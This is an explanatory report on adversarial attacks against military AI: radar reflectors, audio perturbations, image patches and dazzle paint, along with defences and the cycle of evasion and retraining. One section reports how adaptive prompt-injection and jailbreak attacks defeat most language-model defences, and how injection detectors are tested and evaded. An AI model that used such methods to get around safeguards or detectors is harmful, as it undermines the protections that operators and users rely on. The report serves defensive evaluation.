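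RAND tested corner reflectors, which are three plates of reflective material joined at right angles so that they send a radar pulse back towards its source. They are cheap and portable. A reflector one foot wide can return as strong an echo as an ordinary object with an area of 500 square metres, and it shows up as a bright spot that can hide whatever is beside it.

The researchers trained a detector to find military vehicles and name their type, using public radar images of ten types of vehicle pasted into larger radar scenes. They then calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the images, rather than placing real reflectors outdoors.

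| Condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining the model on such images | 56% |

The score drops as much when a model finds a vehicle but gets its type wrong as when it misses the vehicle, so the fall from 57% to 32% does not mean that the reflectors hid a quarter of the vehicles.

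The recovery to 56% shows that the model could learn to recognise vehicles with a reflector in the middle. RAND did not report testing the retrained model with reflectors of another size or in other positions, which an adversary might try. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or enough small ones, would cover a vehicle completely, and that retraining could not then help the model recognise it. But they consider reflectors a poor way to hide, because the bright spots attract attention and may lead the other side to send a camera.

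An adversary could also exploit a weakness in the radar itself by transmitting false signals that add noise or fake objects to the image. RAND left this out of its tests because it would fool human analysts as well as the model.

No later field test has demonstrated an attack on a model that recognises targets in radar images. *SAIPAS* (2025), which also simulates corner reflectors, states that nobody had physically demonstrated one. Researchers still commonly call simulated attacks "physical adversarial attacks", so that phrase in a paper's title is not evidence that anyone placed a reflector beside a real vehicle.

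### Disguising a voice

For intercepted speech, RAND's researchers assumed that a speaker wants to defeat the software but still be understood by a human listener. They used clips of 100 people speaking Mandarin to test a model that picks out a known speaker from a recording.

One of the attacks, published by Carlini and Wagner in 2018, adds crafted noise too faint for a listener to notice. The researchers used it to make a model transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The attack needed full access to the model and about a minute of computing for each second of sound. The other attacks made crude changes to the signal.

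| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Crafted noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound wave. Reducing it by only 10% lowered the model's accuracy significantly, although a listener would not notice the difference. The model was sensitive to ordinary variations in recording, which could arise without an adversary.

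The comparison puts the crafted attack at a disadvantage, because the researchers computed the noise to fool a transcription model and then played it to a different model that identifies speakers. The fall from 82% to 70% therefore measures how well the attack transferred between two tasks. An attack built against the speaker model might have done much better.

When the researchers plotted the recordings by their statistical properties, clips with crafted noise were also much harder to tell from the originals than the other altered clips, which formed separate groups. A service with a large collection of ordinary recordings could use such a comparison to flag crude tampering. It could also train its model on recordings at many sampling rates, or convert them all to the lowest rate, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy for the most effective attack.

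Nearly all of this testing took place on a computer. The crafted noise stopped working after the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. In a separate transmission, the static was so strong that the software could not transcribe even the unaltered clips, so that trial provides no evidence about the attack. Zhang and colleagues cite another team's method, FAKEBOB, which succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests without access to the model's internals. They add that such experiments typically put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

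### RAND's conclusion and the later tests

Based on these experiments, RAND judges that hiding attacks pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. Zhang and colleagues cite the knowledge an attacker needs, the cheaper alternatives, and the difficulty of delivering an attack in the real world.

The evidence is strongest on the difficulty of delivering an attack. The Jeep test showed that an attack can lose much of its effect between the computer and the camera. By contrast, RAND's digital test of five levels of attacker knowledge found that knowing less made little difference. Only the speech test included a direct comparison with simpler methods, and the crude changes worked better. The researchers did not compare patches with a tarpaulin or camouflage net.

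They consider the image attacks impractical and the radar attacks no worse than older forms of deception, but write that attacks on speech models "could be approaching operational relevance". Their conclusion about all three rests on one field test, one simulation and a set of mostly digital experiments.

Woo and Lee's paper on patches for cars reports new digital results, but its physical results appear to come from the field test that Du and colleagues published in 2021. In the digital tests, on images of the side street, roof patches cut the detector's mAP from 56% to 6%, and a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%. The table of physical results matches Du and colleagues' table row for row, its caption cites an earlier source, and the numbers of video frames add up to the same totals. The physical figures should therefore count only once. This affects how to read later reviews,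 because Shrestha and colleagues cite both papers.

Shrestha and colleagues' study is the newest test, and on balance it supports RAND. They built a simulated city in which a virtual drone photographed vehicles from about 20 to 60 metres, and computed a two-metre roof decal using only colours their printer could produce. They subtracted the success rate of an ordinary design of the same size from the decal's, so the result measures what the computed pattern adds.

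The decal made four detectors miss 3% to 5% of the vehicles they had found before, and the ordinary design made them miss 1% to 5%. The decal's computed pattern added at most two percentage points. Results varied far more against models that label every pixel of an image. DeepLabv3 failed on 77% of vehicles with the decal and 17% with the ordinary design, while SegFormer-B2 failed on 2% with the decal and none with the ordinary design.

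The limit to printable colours does not explain the decal's weaknesses. Compared with an otherwise identical decal that could use a wider range of screen colours, the printable one worked better against three of the six models trained to label pixels by fixed categories. It worked worse against two of the four detectors and a model that takes its categories from a written prompt. A good printer profile therefore would not solve an attacker's larger problem, which is that the same decal works on some models and barely affects others.

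For the physical part of the study, the researchers printed small decals and photographed die-cast model vehicles with and without them. The models can appear the same size as real vehicles in an aerial photograph, because an object at a twentieth of the scale and a twentieth of the distance fills the same number of pixels. No attack succeeded, but the researchers claim only that the true success rate is probably below 13.3%.

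The simulation had predicted a 12.1% success rate, so the test could not distinguish a decal that works as predicted from one that does not work at all. If the 13.3% is a standard 95% upper limit, it corresponds to 21 attempts without a success. A decal that worked 12.1% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in about 7% of such experiments. Distinguishing the two more confidently would take more photographs, and photographs of tabletop models would still lack the haze, dust and vibration of a real flight.

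## Defences and the attacks designed against them

Most of the attacks on imagery, speech and text described so far targeted unhardened models. An intelligence service can train its model to resist altered inputs, clean or screen inputs before the model processes them, or keep the adversary from learning how the system works. These measures usually have drawbacks even when nobody is attacking, and researchers have defeated many of them with attacks designed for the purpose.

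### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until its average loss on the training images is small. Adversarial training also attacks the model as it learns and teaches it the right label for each altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the objective as

min_θ E[ max_δ∈S L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

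Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over training images x and their labels y. In the inner part, the attacker searches for the most damaging permitted change, and in the outer part, the defender searches for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change.

The training software runs projected gradient descent against the current model on a batch of images, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch. It has to compute new attacks each time because every adjustment changes which alterations fool the model. Preparing one set of altered images in advance would take less computation, but models trained that way fail quickly against adaptive attacks, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

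Bartoldson and colleagues report that a round of adversarial training with the usual ten steps of projected gradient descent takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. They trained their best model to classify the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, using 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

In April 2026 that model led RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests hardened models with AutoAttack and records any stronger result researchers find. The last row below comes from RobustBench's separate list for CIFAR-100, a dataset of pictures of the same size in 100 categories.

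| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Best hardened network, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Highest-ranked mix of hardened and ordinary networks, CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Best hardened network, CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Finding vehicles is an easier problem than CIFAR-10, but telling many types of vehicle apart may be more like CIFAR-100.

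The first two rows compare a hardened network with a much smaller ordinary one, so the drop of about one point in ordinary accuracy may understate the effect of hardening. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 hardened models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. At the budgets RobustBench uses for small changes to every pixel, the hardened models were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a related design because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one. Leaving those out narrows the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and barely changes the other two.

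Suppose hardening lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images by 7.6 percentage points but lets it classify 53% of attacked images correctly, the average for the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison. If the unhardened model gets every attacked image wrong, hardening raises overall accuracy only when attackers alter more than about 12% of the images. In the earlier example of a day's queue, only 50 of 100,000 images show a target, so an adversary who hides vehicles can alter at most 0.05% of the queue.

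The service should decide whether to harden its model by comparing the extra targets it would find with the extra false alarms its analysts would have to open. Overall accuracy favours not hardening, but those 50 images are the ones the service is looking for. If hardening raised the false-positive rate by one percentage point, analysts would have about 1,000 more images to open each day, which would nearly double their queue.

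Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the model met in training. Even for that kind, accuracy under attack falls as the budget, the maximum change allowed to each pixel, grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained on ten-step attacks classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. Paint on a truck's roof can change pixels by more than any of these budgets allows, so a service worried about painted trucks would have to include patches in the training attacks and guess their size and position.

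More computing power alone will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. They estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. In a small test, people also labelled only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because the attack had sometimes changed what the image appeared to show. A perfect score is therefore impossible on this benchmark, but robust accuracy of 74% is still well below human performance.

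### Certified robustness

AutoAttack can reveal a weakness in a model, but a model that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack. Certified robustness instead provides a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer.

Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for any classifier. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and answers with the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius:

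R = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Since 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand for two labels with a straight boundary between them. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "vehicle" side, the original image lies 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies fall on the other side. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary would let the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

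The radius limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes each by the same amount c, the total is c × √150,528, or about 388c, so the guarantee holds only while c is below about 0.0017, which is less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps.

An attacker who concentrates the change on a few pixels can alter each one more. The two-metre roof decal discussed earlier filled about 36 by 36 pixels, or 3,888 colour values. The same radius allows each value to change by about 0.01, less than three brightness steps. Any paint that a camera could distinguish from the original roof would exceed this limit.

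A larger σ widens the radius only if the classifier still recognises the noisier copies. Noise of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, enough to obscure a vehicle a few pixels wide, and developers normally have to train the classifier on noisy images to make it work at all. The method also multiplies the computation, so a service that classified 100,000 images a day using 1,000 noisy copies of each would have to run the model 100 million times a day. The system can only estimate the probabilities from a sample, so it uses cautious estimates, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

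The guarantee also applies to wrong answers. If the smoothed model misclassifies an unaltered truck as a boulder, it will still classify it as a boulder after small changes.

Other methods calculate limits on the network's output for all permitted changes to the input, without adding noise. RobustBench lists one small network with provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, close to the proven figure. But the network classified only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, less than half the accuracy of the best hardened models.

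### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning changes an input before the model processes it, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. Examples described earlier include rounding pixel values and restating a claim in simple language.

To defend against patches, Zhang and colleagues propose in their RAND study that the searching side (Blue) resize each image to several scales, run a model suited to each scale and combine the results. A patch computed for one scale seldom works at another, so they consider it extremely unlikely that one patch would fool the models at every scale. If running several models takes too much computing power, they suggest a single model that can find targets at the smallest possible size, which would force the hiding side (Red) to use an enormous patch.

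They do not report testing either idea. If Red knows about the resizing, it can include it in its search for a pattern, as expectation over transformation does for distance and angle. The pattern then has to work at every scale, which is harder but not necessarily impossible. If it fools the model at only some scales, the conflicting results could lead Blue to send the image to a person.

Cleaning an input can also remove real information. Blurring an image to weaken an adversarial pattern also blurs the outline of a truck in it, and simplifying an intercepted message may delete a qualification the analyst needs.

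### Detecting suspicious inputs

A detector is a second model that classifies each input as tampered with or not, either before or after the first model processes it. Adding a detector requires no change to the first model.

When the day's queue included evasion, the model missed 40 of 50 targets and discarded about 99,000 images. Suppose the service runs a detector on the discarded images that flags 90% of altered images and 1% of the rest. The detector would recover 36 of the 40 missed targets but also flag about 990 empty images, so analysts would open about twice as many images as before. For many services, the recovered targets would be worth the extra work.

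The detector's 90% success rate assumes that the adversary prepared its patterns without considering the detector. But the detector is also a classifier, so the methods that evade classifiers work on it too. An adversary who knows about it can search for a pattern that lowers the scores of both models. If that reduces the detector's success rate to 10%, the service recovers 4 targets instead of 36 and still has to open about 990 extra images.

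### Secrecy and swapped models

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of depriving Red of useful knowledge, using the small CIFAR-10 classifier from their test of five knowledge levels.

One defence is to split the training data into several parts and train a separate model on each. The defender uses one model and keeps the others in reserve. If the defender learns that someone has stolen the model's parameters, it switches to another model, and the attacker's white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box attack. The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Under a black-box attack, a single model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while three models, each trained on a third of the data, kept 10% to 12%.

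A white-box attack cut the single model's accuracy to 8%. Swapping therefore gains two to four points if a theft occurs and Blue notices it in time, and loses six to eight points if no theft occurs. If p is the probability of theft and the split models keep 11% accuracy, the two options break even when 18 − 10p = 11, so p would have to exceed 70% for swapping to be the better choice. Zhang and colleagues likewise consider the method sensible only when a white-box attack is highly likely. Neither option left Blue with a useful model, since guessing would score 10%. Splitting would reduce accuracy less if Blue had far more data than it needed.

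In the second defence, Blue scrambles the pixels of each image in an order that Red would find hard to reproduce. This made Red's attacks much less effective regardless of what Red knew about the model. It also reduced Blue's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%, because such networks recognise shapes from neighbouring pixels, which scrambling separates. Accuracy fell from 73% to 53% if the 20% means percentage points, or to about 58% if it is a relative fall.

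Zhang and colleagues left open what happens when Red learns of the defence. A fixed scrambling order rearranges the pixels without destroying information, so an attacker who knew the order could compute gradients through it exactly. Blue would then have to choose a new order and train a new model.

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, and rely only on secrets that they can replace easily, such as a password. A model's design is a poor secret because contractors, allies and former staff may know it and replacing it takes months. A service can withhold the model's answers more easily than it can hide the design, and those answers are very useful to an attacker, as Mamede and colleagues found in their deepfake study.

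### Why defences pass fixed tests and fail adaptive ones

A defence can pass a fixed test just by blocking the usual attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, as rounding does. Its attacks worked around this, defeating six of the seven completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests.

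A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses that the defence does nothing to hide. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared a new attack with the standard one on the same CIFAR-10 models, allowing each to change only a few pixels. The new attack succeeded in 455 cases where the standard one failed, and the reverse happened in 263 cases. Testing with either attack alone would therefore have overestimated the models' robustness.

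RobustBench records a case in which an adaptive attack reversed an apparent gain in robustness. Researchers added an operation to the leading CIFAR-10 model that suppresses small variations inside the network. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack that took the added operation into account, it was 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score.

Nasr and colleagues recently tested 12 defences meant to protect language models from prompt injection and from jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain forbidden answers. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

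| Kind of defence | Number tested | How it works | Success of the strongest adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | 3 | Extra text tells the model what to obey or refuse | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | The model learns to resist examples of past attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | 4 | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
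| Secret tests | 2 | The system runs a hidden check that an injection should disrupt | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

The rates come from different test sets, so they don't establish which kind of defence is best. They do show that testing only with fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Against one model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. In a separate contest, more than 500 participants defeated every defence they tried. On a subset of scenarios they succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

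In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two advantages that an "adaptive" attacker can have. A "defence-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, and an "iterative-adaptive" attacker learns from the results of repeated attempts. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of feedback. Against one of the secret tests, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

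An adversary of an intelligence service may know the defence from published papers but seldom gets feedback, so neither figure describes its success rate. That rate could be much lower, but a service that has tested only a list of old attacks has not measured it.

### A detector under both tests

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that removes injected instructions from documents before a language model reads them. It converts text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For each sentence, it computes the sentence's own embedding and measures how much the embedding of the user's question and the whole document changes when the sentence is removed. A small classifier uses both results to score the sentence, and the system deletes every sentence that scores above a threshold.

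The researchers tested the detector and ten rival defences with language-model agents that carry out tasks such as banking and travel booking. The fixed attack used standard wording for every defence. The adaptive attack had no access to the detector's internals, but it could try wordings on the defended agent and revise them. These are some of the results for one agent on one set of tasks:

| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
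|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| PIGuard, a rival detector | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| DataFilter, a language model that deletes instructions | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The adaptive attack succeeds more than three times as often against PIGuard as against the new detector. The two detectors look equally secure when tested only with the fixed attack.

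The 8.0% is probably too low for a determined attacker. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one (52.5% against 59.6%), although an adaptive attacker could have used the fixed wording. Nasr and colleagues, using a different attack and set-up, succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, compared with 26.7% here. Measured robustness depends on the tester's effort as well as on the defence.

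Liu and colleagues also applied adversarial training to the detector, using injections that a language model had reworded. On the same tasks, this could reduce the adaptive attack's success to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks. On banking tasks, the agents became more secure and completed almost as many tasks as before, but on tasks involving the software site GitHub, they completed far fewer and gained little protection.

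A captured document may contain real orders, such as an instruction to move a convoy, that an analyst needs to read. A detector that deletes sentences resembling instructions could delete this evidence, a risk these tests did not cover. Liu and colleagues' method considers context, which might help it distinguish such orders from instructions aimed at the model, but they tested it only on simulated office and consumer tasks in English.

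Training against a more successful attacker does not always give a stronger defence. A study by He and colleagues used two automated attackers to generate training examples for a language-model agent. The first fooled the original agent 69% of the time and the second 33%. After training on the first attacker's examples, the agent fell for 47.5% of the strongest unseen attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on the second's. The researchers partly attribute this to repetition, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to reword one effective trick thousands of times.

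The method developed by He and colleagues rewards the attacker for finding new tricks. Agents trained with it fell for 0% to 10% of iterative-adaptive attacks on one benchmark. The developers reported these figures themselves, as did the developers of other defences whose near-zero rates Nasr and colleagues later overturned. However, He and colleagues did use attacks that revise their wording after every failure.

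### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders can argue that a defence need not be unbreakable, as long as breaking it takes too many resources. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this argument. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they note that cryptography is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. But they reject the argument for a defence that an attacker can defeat in 24 hours with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

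Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends partly on how often the attacker has to pay it. If a defence doubles the cost of computing a pattern from $5,000 to $10,000, an adversary with 50 trucks that can all use the same pattern pays an extra $100 per truck, which is unlikely to deter anyone. If every truck needed its own pattern, the extra cost would be $5,000 per truck.

A partial defence can also be enough when the attacker has to succeed many times. Suppose an altered truck has an 80% chance of evading detection by the model on each satellite pass, and a defence reduces this to 50%. If the passes are independent, the truck's chance of evading detection on all five of five passes falls from 33% to 3%. The gain is smaller when the passes are not independent, as with RAND's video frames.

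Making evasion more expensive is least useful against an adversary that needs to succeed only once, values that success highly and has a state's budget. It works better against smugglers or spammers, who have less to spend and can often choose an easier target.

Cheaper ways of hiding also limit what a defence can achieve. If a $200 tarpaulin conceals a truck just as well, the adversary will switch to it once a computed pattern costs more than that, and further hardening against computed patterns would not help the service find the truck.

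## The cycle of detection, retraining and new evasion

When a service hardens its model, the adversary looks for another way past it, and the service then has to change the model again. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest mathematically for spam filters, ten years before the fast gradient sign method appeared. The paper noted that nearly all data-mining software relied on the assumption that the data would look the same if nobody were classifying it. Spammers break this assumption by rewriting their emails to get past the filter. It also named aerial surveillance and counter-terrorism among the other fields with the same problem.

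### A spam filter and a spammer take turns

Dalvi and colleagues described the contest as a game in which the spam filter and the spammer each have gains and losses. Letting spam through counts as a small loss for the filter, and blocking a genuine email counts as a much larger one. The spammer gains when a spam email arrives, but each change reduces that gain because a heavily altered email sells less. The spammer therefore alters an email only if some alteration would fool the filter and still leave a gain.

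The filter was naive Bayes, the standard method for detecting spam at the time. It gives each word a positive weight if the word is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in genuine email, then adds up the weights. Suppose an email scores 3 points above the spam threshold, and the spammer can add words with weights of −1.2, −1.0, −0.9 and −0.5. Adding the first three lowers the score by 3.1, which takes the email below the threshold. In the experiments the spammer gained 20 units for each delivered email and lost 1 unit for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

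The researchers then built a second filter that takes the spammer's best move into account. For each incoming email x′, it calculates

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum covers every spam email x that the spammer would have turned into exactly x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would have left it alone. An email stuffed with innocent words can therefore still count as spam, if a spammer would have produced it from an obvious one.

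They tested both filters on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. In the results below, blocking a genuine email carried ten times the penalty of letting a spam email through.

| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

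The second filter also blocked fewer genuine emails, because it was designed on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages, and so treated undisguised ones as probably genuine. However, the formula gives a spam email zero probability of being spam if the spammer could have disguised it but didn't. A spammer who stopped disguising emails would get them through until someone retrained the filter again.

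When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a spam filter repeatedly adapt to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. This happened because the spammer kept adding whichever words the filter rated least like spam. Retraining then turned those words into signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, the next retraining made the filter treat them as harmless again. A service that retrains its model only on the latest evasions could make old ones work again in the same way, which is a reason to keep old examples in the training data.

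The researchers would have preferred to calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own, but they gave up because the number of possible strategies is enormous and real opponents don't play perfectly. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) still described finding the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims as an open problem. They noted that in most of the related security games previously studied, the equilibrium requires the defender to choose at random so the attacker can't predict the defence.

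The spammer in this model knows the first filter exactly and learns about later filters from their decisions. People under surveillance would usually have less information and so take longer to respond to each change.

### RAND's response loop

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues looked at how long each side takes to respond. They drew on electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis kept building radars and devices to defeat each other's radars. They concluded that what mattered most was how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement. They adapted the American strategist John Boyd's decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) to a military whose AI is under attack.

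| Stage | What the searching side does | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Notices that something is fooling the model | Highly variable; depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks and statistical alerts |
| Decide | Develops software patches, countermeasures and new procedures | Days to weeks |
| Act | Deploys the changes and trains people to use them | Hours for software, weeks for people |

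One study argues that the technical fix is the easy part, because retraining a model against one known example is often trivial. In the study's radar simulation, retraining restored nearly all of the accuracy lost to reflectors. The study therefore predicts that an attack will work only once if the searching side discovers it. Hiding attacks are harder to discover than decoys. Decoys also help the searching side to retrain, since every false alarm that an analyst rejects can become a labelled training example.

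Zhang and colleagues also recommend preparing by following the published research, listing what each attack requires and reproducing the attacks. They could not reproduce some of the attacks and suspected that the papers had reported only the most favourable examples.

### How much of the time an evasion works

Suppose the evader takes A days to find a working evasion, the service takes D days to notice it and then R days to fix the model, and the evader starts again when the fix takes effect. Each cycle lasts A + D + R days, and the evasion works during D + R of them. The share of the time during which the evader can hide is

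(D + R) / (A + D + R)

| Situation | A (find) | D (notice) | R (fix) | Evasion works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | 41% of the time |
| The evader automates the search | 1 day | 14 days | 7 days | 95% |
| The service also automates the fix | 1 day | 14 days | 6 hours | 93% |
| The service also notices within a day | 1 day | 1 day | 6 hours | 56% |
| The evader searches slowly, the service responds quickly | 30 days | 1 day | 6 hours | 4% |

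Automating the fix barely helps if noticing a miss still takes two weeks. The share of time the model is exposed depends only on the ratio of the attacker's search time (A) to the time the service takes to notice and fix a miss (D + R), so it would not change if automation made both sides ten times as fast. The danger for the service is that software can speed up the search and the fix much more easily than it can speed up noticing a miss.

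The formula assumes that an evasion works perfectly until the fix and never afterwards, that the fix does not make an older evasion work again, and that all three times are the same in every cycle. It also assumes that the evader learns immediately when an evasion stops working and only then starts looking for another.

An evader can shorten the gaps by searching for the next evasion while the current one still works. If the search takes 30 days, and detection and retraining together take 21 (14 plus 7), an evader who starts each search as soon as the previous one ends would have the next pattern ready 9 days after the fix. Evasion would then work for 21 of every 30 days, or 70% of the time. If the search took less than 21 days, there would be no gap.

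An evader who does not learn of the fix does worse. If the trucks carry the old paint for another 30 days before their owner realises it has failed, the cycle lasts 81 days and the share falls to 26%. This gives the service a reason to hide what it knows, for example by not striking every truck it newly recognises, although some of those trucks then get through.

An evader can also learn by provoking a reaction. The War on the Rocks article *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, describes a fake radio call he made in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, soldiers came out of a bunker to check the trench, so he knew the Russians were listening and held the position. He now runs a company that develops decoys, and what he writes about the effect of such deception on automated classifiers is his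 proposal, not something he observed.

A search time of one day is realistic for text or software, where the evader can use a new version as soon as it exists. For vehicles, A also includes the time needed to repaint them, which faster computation does not shorten. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an adversary is unlikely to keep repainting football-field-sized patches like theirs if the other side can detect each one within a few days.

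### Checking what the model discards

A service can shorten D by having people check a random sample of the items its model discarded. If a share p of the discarded items are evasions, the chance that n checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 10,000 discarded items is an evasion, it takes about 30,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the fraction of discarded items that are evasions.

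On average, the first find would come after 10,000 checks, so noticing within 14 days would take about 700 checks a day. Analysts in the earlier example opened about 1,045 images a day, so this audit would add about two thirds to their work. Evasions were more common in that example, with 40 missed targets among about 99,000 discarded images, so about 7,400 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, the model missed 5 targets even on an ordinary day, and 7,400 checks would find at least one of those about 31% of the time, so a single find does not prove that anyone is evading the model.

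Analysts can reduce the number of checks by focusing on images where evasions are likely. Suppose half of all evasions occur in the 10% of images that show roads near military bases. The rate there is five times as high, or 1 in 2,000, so about 6,000 checks give the same 95% chance of finding at least one. Some checks should still be random, because an adversary who knew where the analysts were looking would use other roads.

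These numbers hold only if the checker recognises every evasion in the sample. People who look at thousands of empty fields in a row may overlook a truck, and if they spot only half of the evasions, the audit needs twice as many checks. The service can measure the miss rate by adding images of known targets to the sample and counting how many the checkers find.

Finding one such vehicle may also not provide enough data to repair the model. If retraining needs thousands of examples, the service has to search its archive for images of similar vehicles or produce such images itself. The repair then takes much longer than the few hours RAND allows for installing new software.

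### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with black and white markings began to circulate on social media. On 30 May, the defence site Defense Express reported on a striped KamAZ truck, and the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media relayed the report. On 1 June, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described at least two patterns on two makes of truck. One had fairly straight stripes and the other had swirling, leaf-like shapes, and in both the paint covered even the wheels and tyres.

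The paint appeared during a Ukrainian drone campaign against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front line, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. *Тактика от 100 години*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, cites a monitoring group that located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

Accounts of the paint's purpose come from pro-Russian bloggers and from experts' inferences. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana, cites one blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems. A drone warfare expert at Cornell University told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

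Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint on Russian trucks makes them "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model learned from. He said developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and the cycle would start again.

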